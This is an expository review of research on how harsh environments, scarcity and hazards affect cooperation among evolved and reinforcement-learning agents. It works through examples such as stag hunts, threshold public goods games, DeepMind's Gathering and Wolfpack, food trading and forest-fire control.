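According to *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs*, the results for cooperation that requires a small sacrifice and cooperation that requires a large one swap when the neighbours are unequal enough. Suppose that one neighbour owns 90 per cent of the store, or 18 of its 20 units, where equal neighbours would own 10 each. When complementarity rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a lone defender saves a tenth of the store instead of half.

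When defending takes 6 units, the richer neighbour defends alone in the milder environment because doing so saves 9 of its own units. In the harsher environment it would save only 1.8, so nobody defends. With equal neighbours, the same change would turn no defence into a chance of joint defence. When defending takes 1.5 units, the richer neighbour defends alone in the milder environment because the poorer one's help would add only 1 unit to the poorer one's share. In the harsher environment that help adds 1.8, and the richer neighbour would still save 1.8 by defending alone, so both defend. Equal neighbours would both defend in the milder environment, but in the harsher one they would do so only if enough others did.

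These predictions are hard to test in nature. De Jaegher points out that larger prey may make each hunter's help more important while also making the hunt more costly, so a change in behaviour could come from either effect. In a simulation, an experimenter can set the two separately.

The effect of harshness also changes if the group can withhold benefits from those who don't contribute. De Jaegher (2019), in *Harsh environments*, calls such benefits club goods and finds that harshness then consistently discourages cooperation. Suppose, for example, that only defenders may eat from the food store. In the mild world, where one defender is enough, defending always earns 7 and staying at home earns 0, so everyone defends. In the harsh world, which needs two defenders, anyone who stays at home already gets nothing, so withholding food from them changes nothing, and defence still spreads only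 if the initial share of defenders is above 30 per cent.

The rule therefore raises cooperation in the mild world from 70 to 100 per cent, so harshness cannot raise it further. The rule doesn't reduce cooperation at either level of harshness. A group that can exclude free riders might cooperate more than other groups and still respond worse to hardship. De Jaegher found a consistent common-enemy effect in the opposite case of "charity goods", which benefit only those who don't contribute.

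### Larger groups

In a larger group, a defender makes a difference only when exactly enough others defend. De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, studied groups of n in which the good survives if at least k members contribute. An agent's own contribution decides the outcome only if exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 members contribute. If a share p of the population contributes, the chance of this is

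(n − 1 choose k − 1) × p^(k − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − k).

Contributing pays when this chance is above c/V. With two neighbours, the chance is 1 − p if one defender is enough and p if both must defend. Setting each equal to 0.3 gives p = 0.7 and p = 0.3, the same as the earlier results.

For nine neighbours with the same V = 10 and c = 3, the formula gives:

| Defenders needed out of 9 | Where the population settles |
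|---|---|
| 1 | 14% defend |
| 3 | 29% defend, if over 21% do at the start; otherwise nobody |
| 4, 5 or 6 | nobody defends |
| 7 | 79% defend, if over 71% do at the start; otherwise nobody |
| 9 | everyone defends, if over 86% do at the start; otherwise nobody |

Raising the requirement from three defenders to five ends cooperation, but raising it to seven makes cooperation possible again. When about half the population defends, the number of defenders varies widely between groups, so the chance that exactly four others defend, making a fifth defender decisive, is never more than 27 per cent. Groups vary less when nearly everybody defends, so each member's effort is more likely to be decisive.

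The cooperative outcome may still be unlikely, even where it is possible. If every starting share of defenders is equally likely, as De Jaegher assumes, nine neighbours who need seven defenders have a 29 per cent chance of reaching it. If they need all nine, the chance is 14 per cent. When seven are needed, a modest shock could also push the share of defenders from 79 per cent to below 71 per cent, after which defence would collapse and not recover by itself.

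These results assume that groups form at random. De Jaegher notes that simulations in which players interact with neighbours on a network have found the opposite. In those simulations, cooperation is highest when the group needs a moderate number of contributors, which is when cooperators gain most from having other cooperators nearby. Agents that move around a grid may be more like players on a network than members of random groups, so cooperation among them may not dip when a moderate number of contributors is needed.

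The effect also depends on how harshness is measured. De Jaegher (2017), in *Harsh environments and the evolution of multi-player cooperation*, measured it by complementarity and the number of attacks instead of a threshold. At intermediate costs, cooperation became more likely and then less likely as conditions worsened. Some studies of plants show a similar hump-shaped pattern.

### When a hare is not enough

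Needing more food to survive can change agents' behaviour even if the payoff differences between cooperating and defecting stay the same. Suppose that a stag is worth 2 units to each of two partners and a hare is worth 1. If each hunter uses up 0.5 units staying alive, every payoff falls by 0.5, and neither greed nor fear changes. But the amount of food needed can affect the choice if hunters starve when they get too little. A hunter who needs 0.5 units can live on hares, and hunting stag only adds the risk of a partner who doesn't help. If the hunter needs 1.5 units, only a stag provides enough food to survive.

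Ibbotson and colleagues built their simulation around this threshold. Hunters wandered around a grid, and two stag hunters who met searched for a stag together. A stag hunter who met a hare hunter followed it, with no chance of food, until the hare hunter caught a hare or one of the two died. The researchers raised the energy that hunters lost per time step from 0.02 to 0.12, and varied the value of a stag from one to five times that of a hare. They ran each combination 100 times and recorded how often each type of hunter was still alive after 50,000 time steps.

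Hare hunters did better when the cost of living was between 0.02 and 0.06. Between 0.07 and 0.09, stag hunters became more likely to survive than hare hunters as the value of a stag increased. At 0.10, only stag hunters could survive.

Cooperation did badly in easy conditions because hare hunters were common. They survived easily and kept pairing up with stag hunters, who lost time and energy on hunts that could not feed them. Harsh conditions killed the hare hunters, which made it easier for the remaining stag hunters to find each other. Harshness thus helped cooperators partly by changing whom they met, which, in terms of the food store, raised p.

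To test how much these wasted partnerships mattered, Ibbotson and colleagues let stag hunters ask a potential partner what it was hunting and walk away from hare hunters. Neither type then had an overall advantage at costs of 0.02 to 0.06. Above 0.06, stag hunters dominated, and they could survive even at 0.12, the harshest setting. Cooperating had therefore been a disadvantage in easy conditions largely because the simulation kept mismatched partners together. Cooperative agents that can recognise or leave a bad partner may need much less harshness to succeed.

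The researchers also analysed the hunt mathematically and found that harsh conditions again favoured stag hunters, but only if a stag kept a hunter well fed for long enough. Otherwise, hare hunters always won. Harshness can favour a cooperative strategy only if that strategy brings in enough to live on. Similarly, nobody defends the food store once its value falls to 2.

In the online version, 132 students made 3,098 hunting decisions in settings with different costs of living. Players tended to switch to stag when their energy was low and to hare when it was high. Each unit of energy lost raised the odds of switching to stag rather than hare by about 6 per cent in the easier settings and 21 per cent in the harder ones. The setting by itself explained at most about 1 per cent of the variation in the direction of switches.

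Ibbotson and colleagues interpret this as people turning to cooperation when starvation is near. But the instructions told players that a hare would bring 100 calories for certain and that a stag offered a 50 per cent chance of 200. Both choices were worth the same on average, and a player who needed more than 100 calories to survive had good reason to gamble. The researchers themselves compare the result to the way hungry animals take more risks when foraging. To separate cooperation from risk-taking, an experiment would also need to offer a solitary gamble with the same odds.

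### What learning adds

A learning agent would respond to the hunters' cost of living only if starvation reduced its rewards. Changes in the value of cooperating, such as those at the food store, directly affect its rewards. But when a game has two stable outcomes, the payoffs don't determine which one learners reach.

Agents that begin by choosing at random defend about half the time. Suppose they learn gradually and at the same pace, and the store needs two defenders. If defending costs 3, the tipping point is 0.3, and they learn to defend because they already do so more often than that. If it costs 6, the tipping point rises to 0.6, so they learn to stay at home and earn 0, although each would earn 4 if they all defended. A small rise in cost, from just under 5 to just over 5, could therefore switch a whole population from full defence to none.

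Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, measured how much the starting point matters in a Stag Hunt. They trained pairs of agents from a 21 × 21 grid of starting policies. With ordinary policy-gradient learning, in which each agent adjusts its policy to raise its own expected return, 27.0 per cent of the starts led to cooperation. When the agents also took account of how their behaviour affected their partner's learning, 42.6 per cent did, with the payoffs unchanged. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same kind of change raised success from 8 per cent to between 32 and 37 per cent.

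Attitudes to risk can also affect whether agents cooperate. In a Stag Hunt that played out over time, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) found that more risk-averse agents settled on hunting hares, with a team return of about 20, while less risk-averse agents settled on hunting stags together and earned about 60. When their partners began to behave erratically, the stag hunters' returns fell sharply, but the hare hunters' returns barely changed. If harshness makes partners less reliable, it could undo cooperation that agents have already learned.

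Exploration, the agents' tendency to try actions that don't currently look best, can move them between outcomes. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) started learners near different outcomes of a game with ten actions, raised their exploration until they acted at random, and then gradually reduced it to zero. They all ended up at the same outcome, the best one in this game. The food store example suggests why agents won't always reach the best outcome this way. As their exploration falls, agents that were acting at random should move toward the action with the highest payoff against a partner who defends half the time. That action is defending when the cost of defending is 3, and staying at home when it is 6.

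A steady, moderate amount of exploration can also help cooperation. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players' behaviour affects whether their environment prospers. Exploration kept agents from getting stuck on defection, which helped preserve the prosperous environment and made cooperation more valuable to agents that cared enough about the future. An intermediate level of exploration eliminated the outcome in which agents defect.

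Agents that explore at random must also happen to cooperate before they can learn its value. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) describes a version of the game in which the stag runs away from the hunters. The agents never learned to hunt it, because two agents moving at random were unlikely to reach it at the same moment. A harsher world with fewer or faster stags could make a joint catch even less likely, even if the reward for it stayed the same. Agents might then fail to cooperate in the conditions where cooperation would help them most.

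*Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games* studied groups of five in an environment that switched between three games, and found that learning raised cooperation in weak dilemmas and lowered it in strong ones. The strong dilemma was a public goods game in which each unit contributed returned only 0.6 to the contributor, so an agent always did better by withholding. In the two weaker ones, a single contribution could decide whether the group got anything, as at the food store. Harshness might therefore change cooperation more among learners than among agents with fixed rules, raising it when contributions become decisive and lowering it when they become unproductive.

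That prediction is tentative. In the threshold game, contributors lost nothing if their group fell short, whereas a lone defender of the store loses 3. The comparison also assumed that past rewards influence choices only slightly, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The players also shared what they learned, whereas independent learners have only their own experience.

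The baseline matters too. The two fixed rules in that study adjusted to payoffs without copying anyone, whereas research that Zheng and colleagues review compared Q-learners with players who copied successful neighbours. In a public goods game on a grid, the Q-learners could cooperate when contributions were considerably less productive than the imitators needed. As a harsher world made contributions less productive, cooperation would therefore collapse among the imitators first.

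## Scarcity: when trained agents fight over food

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind trained pairs of agents to pick apples in a simulated world and varied how fast the apples grew back. The agents attacked each other more when apples were scarce. Many later studies of conflict and cooperation between trained agents use this game or a variant of it.

### Gathering

The game, Gathering, takes place on a grid. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no reward, so an agent's only reason to do it is to have the apples to itself for a while.

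Each agent saw up to 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It could step in four directions, turn left or right, fire or stand still. Each learned independently by deep Q-learning. The default neural network had two hidden layers of 32 units, which is tiny by current standards. Agents acted at random at first, and still did so on one step in ten by the end of training.

The researchers varied how long apples took to return and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. They trained agents for 40 million steps at each combination and measured aggression by how often agents fired while both were in the game. Agents trained with slow-growing apples or long removals became highly aggressive, firing more often than those trained with fast-growing apples or short removals. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often agents fired,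 it almost always made them fire more.

Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the cost of conflict. Increasing it may not discourage fighting, because the loser is removed and the attacker benefits.

### When an attack pays

An invented example shows how the motive to attack depends on the food supply. Suppose that s apples appear per step, and that one agent can pick at most 0.2 per step because it has to walk between them. Two peaceful agents share the supply equally, up to that limit. An attack takes 5 steps, during which the attacker picks nothing, and removes the rival for 25 steps. The attacker's net gain is then

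25 × (apples per step alone − apples per step when sharing) − 5 × (apples per step when sharing).

| Supply per step (s) | Each agent's share | Picked when alone | Gained over 25 steps | Lost over 5 steps | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.0 |

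The gain from removing the other agent is largest at 0.2 apples per step, which is exactly what one agent can pick. It falls to zero when the supply reaches a third of an apple per step. At 0.4, there are enough apples for both agents to pick as fast as they can, so removing one does not help the other. Leibo and colleagues also found that when apples returned faster than an agent could collect them, even the agents that gave most weight to the future did not learn to attack.

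The removal time matters most at intermediate levels of supply. When supply is 0.1 or 0.2, an attack benefits the attacker if it removes the rival for more than 5 steps. At 0.3, the removal must last more than 15 steps, and at 0.4 no removal is long enough.

The gain also shrinks when food is extremely scarce, because there is little to take. Agents may still attack, since at both 0.1 and 0.2 an attacker earns two thirds more over the 30 steps than it would by sharing. But attacks would become rarer in the poorest world if each one also caused the attacker a fixed loss, such as an injury. If the attacker lost 1.2 apples per attack, attacking would still beat sharing at 0.2 but not at 0.1 or 0.3. Firing in Gathering takes only time, so the game provides little evidence about fights that are dangerous for the attacker.

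### Measuring the payoffs

Leibo and colleagues then measured the payoffs R, S, T and P at each combination of settings by matching cooperating and defecting policies against each other. The cooperating policies were trained in worlds where apples were plentiful and removals short, and the defecting ones in worlds where apples were scarce and removals long.

Some combinations produced no dilemma, but most of the others produced Prisoner's Dilemmas. In these, the greed came from the chance to remove a rival and take all the apples. The fear came from the disadvantage of never firing back. Two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets that time.

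The invented example can be extended to show how the two motives change with supply. Suppose that an aggressive agent attacks as soon as its rival returns, that two aggressive agents take turns, and that a peaceful agent keeps picking its usual share while its rival takes aim. Over 60 steps, the payoffs are:

| Supply per step | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
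| 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 5 | −2 | 3 |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma at the first three levels of supply and a Stag Hunt at the last, 0.4. At that level, an agent no longer gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour (greed), but it still does better to attack an aggressive one (fear). Attacking is therefore the better choice if the agent thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that its neighbour is aggressive. Two agents that learned to fight in a famine could go on fighting after it ends.

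Fighting also wastes less food when food is scarce. At 0.1 and 0.2, two aggressive agents together collect only a sixth less than two peaceful ones, because whichever agent remains can eat everything that grows. At 0.4, they collect 58 per cent less.

A weakness of the real payoff matrices is that many of the matches took place in worlds unlike those in which the policies had trained. An agent trained in a rich world probably had little practice dodging beams, so part of its loss against an aggressive opponent may reflect inexperience. This would make fear look stronger than it would be between agents trained in the same world.

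### Wolfpack and the difficulty of learning

In Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves hunt prey, every wolf within a set distance of a capture (the capture radius) receives a reward. Each wolf receives more for a joint capture than for a lone one, on the idea that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers.

Leibo and colleagues varied the capture radius and the bonus for a joint capture, but did not vary the amount of prey. Increasing either one led to more wolves per capture. The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. They either met before hunting together, or one found the prey and waited for the other. The measured payoffs included examples of all three classic dilemmas.

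The Wolfpack result is evidence that agents hunt together more when joint captures are better rewarded, but it is not evidence about scarcity. The bonus was the ratio of the joint reward to the lone reward, which can rise when the world gets richer or when it gets harsher. The ratio doubles if a joint capture goes from 2 to 4 units while a lone capture stays at 1, which makes the world richer. It also doubles if a lone capture falls from 1 to 0.5 while a joint capture stays at 2, perhaps because there are more scavengers, which makes the world harsher. Testing harshness in Wolfpack would require lowering the lone reward while keeping the joint reward fixed.

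The researchers also changed the learners themselves, and one of the changes had opposite effects in the two games:

| Change to the learner | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on future rewards | more attacks | more lone captures |
| More stored experience to learn from | fewer attacks | fewer lone captures |
| Larger neural network | more attacks | fewer lone captures |

In the tagging example, an attack brings its gain only after a delay, so its value depends heavily on the agent's discount factor. At a supply of 0.2, the net gain of 2.0 apples is worth about 1.6 to an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.14 at a factor of 0.9. At 0.8, an attack is a loss. Leibo and colleagues do not explain the effect in Wolfpack.

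Stored experience probably made agents in Gathering better at avoiding the beam, since dodging benefits more from practice than aiming does. In Wolfpack, it gave agents more chances to learn to hunt together.

Network size had opposite effects in the two games because larger networks helped agents learn the harder behaviour, which was attacking in Gathering and cooperating in Wolfpack. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples while mostly ignoring the other agent, but it has to track a moving rival to hit it. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy, while hunting together requires adjusting to a partner. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) also reports that larger networks made agents in Gathering more aggressive at every level of scarcity.

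Scarcity can therefore give an agent a reason to attack even if the agent is unable to. A weak learner that stays peaceful when food is scarce may simply not have learned to aim.

### What Gathering cannot test

In Gathering, agents can't work together to increase the food supply. They can't plant trees, guard a store or hunt an animal too large for one agent. Cooperating means leaving the other agent alone, which spares it a loss but gives it nothing extra.

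The game therefore can't test the common-enemy effect, which requires a contribution that becomes more valuable as conditions worsen. In Gathering, slower apple regrowth could make agents fight more or leave them as peaceful as before, but it could not give them a new reason to help each other. The result is good evidence that scarcity can teach agents to fight when their only interaction is over food, but it does not show that scarcity favours conflict when agents could also produce food together.

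Leibo and colleagues point out that two agents can still waste less food by not walking toward the same apple. A later study shows how much this can matter.

### Gathering with newer agents

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, studied Gathering with a different learning method. They considered varying the supply of apples to produce peaceful and aggressive agents, but noted that this requires a good understanding of the environment and the ability to alter it, so they changed the rewards instead. Each agent received its own reward plus its partner's reward multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. A higher weight was meant to make agents more cooperative.

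In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write the agents' policies as computer programs. Ten agents ran the same program on a map with about 120 apple sites. After each of three rounds of revision, some models received only the average reward, while others also received measures such as how equally the agents shared the apples.

The best programs, generated by Gemini 3.1 Pro, gathered 4.59 apples per step across the group. Because each apple took 25 steps to return, no group could gather more than about 4.8. Agents trained with simple Q-learning gathered 0.77. Agents that walked to the nearest apple and never fired gathered only 1.29, so avoiding conflict was not enough for a good harvest. In one successful program, each agent kept to the area it could reach first, and none of them fired. A program written with feedback on reward alone also divided the map, but added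 detailed rules for chasing and shooting rivals. The type of feedback hardly affected the harvest in this game.

All ten agents ran the same program, and the model's task was to raise their average reward, so this doesn't test whether selfish agents fight. Taking an apple from another agent left the average unchanged, and time spent aiming lowered it. The time apples took to return was also fixed. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Gallego repeated the original comparison between rich and poor worlds, so the evidence for its result still comes mainly from the 2017 agents.

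Newer research has largely moved to other games. *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of test environments, includes orchards where a patch that agents strip bare never recovers, and one version where two agents must defend a patch together. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extends two of these games with hidden rules that language-model agents must discover. Attacks may even protect the supply in orchards that can run out, since *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes agents that learn to remove rivals so that fewer agents pick the regrowing apples.

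More recent evidence does support the idea that learning can make scarcity worse. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies agents that repeatedly decide whether to try to use a shared resource, such as a charging point, without knowing its capacity or how many others want it. Every attempt carries a penalty. When capacity was small relative to the population, reinforcement learning and a mixture of different AI models both increased overload, while forming groups, which Johnson calls tribes, reduced it. These agents cannot attack each other, so the harm came from competition for the resource alone.

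### Agents that can give

Scarcity might have a different effect if agents could give each other food. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) put four agents in a world where fruits and greens grow on opposite sides of the map. Each step, an agent eats 0.1 units of whatever it carries and receives a reward of 0.1 if it has only one food or 1 if it has both.

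Days and nights last 24 steps each. Agents lose reward in the dark, up to 10 units per step at midnight, unless they stand near a campfire in the middle of the map. They have time to empty one patch during the day, but they can't collect both foods without staying out for part of the night. The world has no rule for exchange, so agents can trade only by dropping half a unit of food, with no guarantee of getting any in return.

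The agents soon learned to gather food by day and wait by the fire at night. They did this without trading for about 45,000 training rounds, then began to drop small amounts of food. After thousands more rounds, they settled into pairs. Partners stood a square apart and each dropped half a unit, then they swapped places and picked up what the other had left. By the end, the four agents exchanged about nine units of fruit and nine of greens over three nights, which was close to the practical maximum.

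Half a unit of food lasts five steps. Trading it gives each partner five mixed meals instead of five plain ones, but each runs out of its own food five steps sooner. The gain is about 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 units of reward, while an agent that drops food and gets nothing back loses only 0.5. Even so, agents guarded their offers closely. When Garbus and Pollack took control of one agent at a time and tried to cheat its partner, the partner took its food back every time. They had more success stealing as outsiders, intercepting food from seven of the eight pairs.

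For some agents, trade also depended on the partner. When the researchers kept an agent's usual partner away from the fire, some traded almost as much with a member of the other pair, while others traded nothing. This resembles the human experiments in which people cooperated with partners they met repeatedly.

### Tolerated theft

In one of the five standard runs, the four agents divided the map unevenly. One gathered both foods and had little need to trade. Two shared a patch of fruit, and the fourth had a patch of greens to itself. With two agents holding fruit and only one holding greens, one fruit holder risked being left out of trade.

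The agent with the greens learned to drop some of them away from the fruit holder it traded with. The other fruit holder went to collect them, which left the two to trade undisturbed. To check whether the dropped greens mattered, Garbus and Pollack took control of the agent with the greens and didn't drop any. The other fruit holder then stood in the way of the trade and tried to grab the food.

Anthropologists and biologists call it tolerated theft when an owner lets others take food because the food isn't worth defending. No agent in this world could fight, so an owner who refused to let others take food lost a chance to trade. The same behaviour appeared in three of ten further runs with unequal supplies of the two foods.

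The giver shared food with the excluded agent because that agent could spoil a trade, so the sharing arose from a kind of conflict. It also depended on the giver having enough to spare. If greens had been so scarce that the giver needed all of them, the gift would have used up the food meant for trade.

The runs with unequal supplies show how a surplus can start an exchange. When one food grew in patches of six units and the other in patches of four, agents with the abundant food at first gave away large amounts for nothing. Six units last 60 steps, longer than a day and a night, so an agent loses nothing by dropping the excess. Agents with the scarcer food still traded, but gave only in return for something. The amounts exchanged gradually became almost equal, although Garbus and Pollack had expected the abundant food to trade at a lower value.

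### A harsher night

Garbus and Pollack also varied the penalty for being in the dark. They trained five groups with the usual penalty of 10, five with a penalty of 3 and five with none. Groups with the highest penalty traded the most and earned the most reward. With a penalty of 3, agents stayed out at night to collect both foods themselves, and they lost more total reward to the dark than agents under the heavier penalty. With no penalty, agents sometimes dropped food they did not need, but few agents gave anything in return.

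A higher penalty can only lower what an agent could earn alone, so it makes the world harsher. Yet these agents cooperated more and ended up better off. Unlike the apple pickers in Gathering, they could benefit from each other, and the penalty made it harder to manage without a partner.

The penalty made a second kind of food harder to collect, however, without changing the amount of food, which was the same in every run. It also drove the agents to the fire, where they spent half their time together with nothing else to do. Garbus and Pollack think this idle time was essential. They point out that in an earlier trading game, agents with similar actions for dropping and picking up food learned not to give it away.

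An experiment could separate the two explanations by putting difficult ground between the patches, which the researchers suggest as another way to discourage agents from collecting both foods. This would make partners valuable without bringing them together. If the agents then didn't trade, the meeting place would be the more likely cause of the original trade.

### When there are too few places to cooperate

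Scarcity can also weaken cooperation without causing fighting. Agents that can choose their partners have a reason to be generous, because generous agents attract better partners. Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, simulated partner choice with 100 individuals whose neural networks evolved over 1,500 generations. The individuals moved between patches of food and decided how much effort to contribute to each one. They could see how many others were on a patch and how cooperative those others had been.

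With the best number of individuals on a patch, each one's payoff was

5x + 5y − x²/2,

where x is its own contribution and y is the average contribution of the others there. Leaving partner choice aside, an individual does best by contributing 5 whatever the others do. If everyone contributes 5, each earns 37.5. If everyone contributes 10, each earns 50, but an individual that drops back to 5 then earns 62.5.

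In the main test, two individuals per patch was ideal, and more cooperative behaviour evolved only when there were at least 50 patches. With 40 patches, the average is 2.5 individuals per patch, so many patches are already too crowded for anyone there to gain by attracting a newcomer. Individuals also have few other places to go, so a selfish one loses little by being unattractive to others.

In Ibbotson and colleagues' stag hunt simulation, by contrast, hardship helped cooperators by killing off poor partners. In Ecoffet and colleagues' model, the population stayed the same size however few patches there were, so scarcity reduced the opportunities to cooperate but not the number of individuals competing for them. Scarcity's effect on the ratio of agents to opportunities may matter more than how little food there is.

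Other evolved agents have become more cooperative under hardship. *Extreme Environments Perpetuate Cooperation* (2022) describes a simulation of early farming societies whose members trade resources. Altruistic trading did better than selfish trading when environmental stress was frequent enough to make conditions extreme. *Resource availability and the evolution of cooperation in a 3D agent-based simulation* (Dal Molin, Kanwal and Stone, 2021) compared four types of population under three patterns of resource supply. The agents differed in how much they shared and whether they preferred certain recipients. The pattern of supply had a greater effect than the agents' initial genes on the kind of society that evolved.

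Stable groups that shared food locally evolved where the food supply rose and fell periodically. The cause could be variance rather than scarcity, as among the valley farmers who lend each other grain. Behaviour in both studies changed through evolution, so they do not show that an individual learner would discover sharing within its lifetime.

### When the rewards change too

Designers fixed the rewards for all the learning agents described so far. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) let the rewards evolve. Their simulated prey ate food and avoided predators. Each newborn had an untrained neural network and had to learn how to behave, but it inherited how rewarding it found food, movement, and the sight of predators and of other prey. Individuals with more energy were more likely to reproduce.

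The prey evolved a stronger dislike of seeing each other when there was less food, but a more positive response to each other's presence when predators were better at catching them. The two forms of harshness had opposite effects. Because the prey could not attack one another, the dislike led to avoidance rather than fighting. Avoidance makes sense when every neighbour is a competitor for food.

The results varied between runs and even within a single population. In one run, a lineage that gathered in groups lived for a long time alongside another whose members kept apart and turned away from predators more strongly. The same level of harshness could therefore produce different social responses.

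An agent's reward can also depend on how closely it is related to others. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, give each agent a string of artificial genes. Its reward is its own payoff plus the payoff of every other agent, multiplied by the share of genes they have in common, h. Helping another agent then pays when

c < h × b,

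where c is what the help takes from the giver and b is what it brings the receiver. This is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why animals make sacrifices for relatives.

The researchers tested the idea on agents that learned to play Prisoner's Dilemmas with one another. In one test, 64 agents could recognise each opponent but could not see its genes. They learned to cooperate with close enough relatives, as the rule predicts. Without the kinship reward, they all defected.

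Rosseau and colleagues have not yet tested their proposal about scarcity. They plan to put such agents in Neural MMO, a simulated world where agents need food and water and can fight. They expect agents to cooperate with even distant relatives while resources are plentiful, and to favour closer ones as resources run short. This could produce divided loyalties. For example, if A shares 60 per cent of its genes with both B and C, but B and C share only 20 per cent with each other, scarcity might turn B and C into enemies while A remains on good terms with both.

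The tagging example suggests how this could work. An attack that gains the attacker 2.0 apples at a supply of 0.2 takes 2.5 from the victim, which loses its share of 0.1 apples for 25 steps. An agent that counts a relative's apples at h times its own therefore leaves that relative alone only if h is above 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8. The same calculation for other levels of supply gives:

| Supply per step | Attacker gains | Victim loses | Peaceful if h is above |
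|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 3.125 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.13 |

At 0.3, A, B and C do not fight. At 0.25, B and C fight each other but not A, as in the proposal. At 0.2, all three fight. Agents spare fewer relatives as food becomes scarcer, but the number stops falling once one agent can eat everything that grows.

Agents can also evolve to feed their relatives when kinship isn't written into the reward. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024) describes this in a world where up to 2,500 agents eat plants and die when their energy runs out. Each empty tile has a 0.3 per cent chance per step of growing a plant. Repeating the experiment with lower chances of growth would show whether parents feed their young more when food is scarce or eat it themselves.

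## Hazard: shared danger and the risk of collapse

Agents with plenty of food can still lose all of it suddenly. The danger may come from outside, such as a predator or a lightning strike, or from the agents themselves, if they use up a resource faster than it regrows. An agent can help protect its neighbours from a fire by acting, for example by clearing a gap in the trees. It can help keep a shared orchard from dying by picking fewer apples, but a greedier neighbour may take the ones it leaves.

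### A forest that can burn

*Cooperative control of environmental extremes by artificial intelligent agents* tested whether learners cooperate against an outside danger. It placed 30 agents on a 10 × 10 grid where trees grow and fires break out at random. The agents benefit from harvesting trees but have to avoid the fires. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so harvesting a tree also removes fuel and protects everyone nearby. If the agents harvest too much, they have few trees left to live on.

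During training, the agents first learned to move in a herd and later settled into a chessboard pattern, which kept many trees standing and prevented large fires. A chessboard works well because it separates the trees. If fire spreads only between squares that share an edge, one spark can burn every tree in a full forest of 100. With trees on only the black squares, the forest still has 50 trees, but a spark burns just one.

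The researchers then measured cooperation in many worlds, varying the chance of regrowth from 0.001 to 0.1 and the chance of fire from 0 to 0.4. Cooperation peaked at a regrowth chance of about 0.04 to 0.06 and a fire chance of about 0.004 to 0.006. (The paper's text and a figure caption give slightly different values.) Cooperation collapsed when there was no fire, too much fire, too few trees or very fast regrowth.

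One of the two collapses related to fire happens when there is no fire, because a gap in the forest then protects nobody. The other happens when fire is very frequent, because trees no longer need a burning neighbour to catch fire, so gaps stop helping. If each tree had a 0.4 chance of igniting by itself at every step, it would last only 2.5 steps on average, however isolated it was.

The effect of regrowth is probably similar. If each empty square has a 0.001 chance of growing a tree at each step, a chessboard with 50 empty squares gains one tree every 20 steps on average, which is very little for 30 agents. Fires also die out quickly in a thin forest. A burning tree can spread fire to at most three squares besides the one it came from, so if a fifth of the squares hold trees, it ignites fewer than one other tree on average. At a regrowth chance of 0.1, the same 50 squares produce five trees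 per step, so gaps close quickly and burnt trees are soon replaced.

A moderate outside danger can therefore teach agents to protect each other. As in the models of shared defence, comparing only two levels of danger could show either a rise or a fall in cooperation. But these agents sacrifice little to protect the forest, because the trees they remove are also their food. The experiment doesn't show that they would clear a gap for no reward.

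### Hiding from a predator

Predators can make learning agents gather in groups. *Learning to flock through reinforcement* (2019) rewarded agents for staying in contact with their neighbours, and raised the question of whether they would also group together if rewarded only for a more basic goal, such as avoiding predators. The title of *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors* (2023) indicates that they would.

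In *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Phan and colleagues, 2019), simulated prey gained 1 point for every step they stayed alive and lost 1,000 when a predator caught them. The predator followed a fixed rule. If several prey were within range, it picked one at random and chased it for a while. Ten prey learned to form a flock, although their reward included no term for neighbours. One agent learned at a time, and the others received a copy of its policy after each episode.

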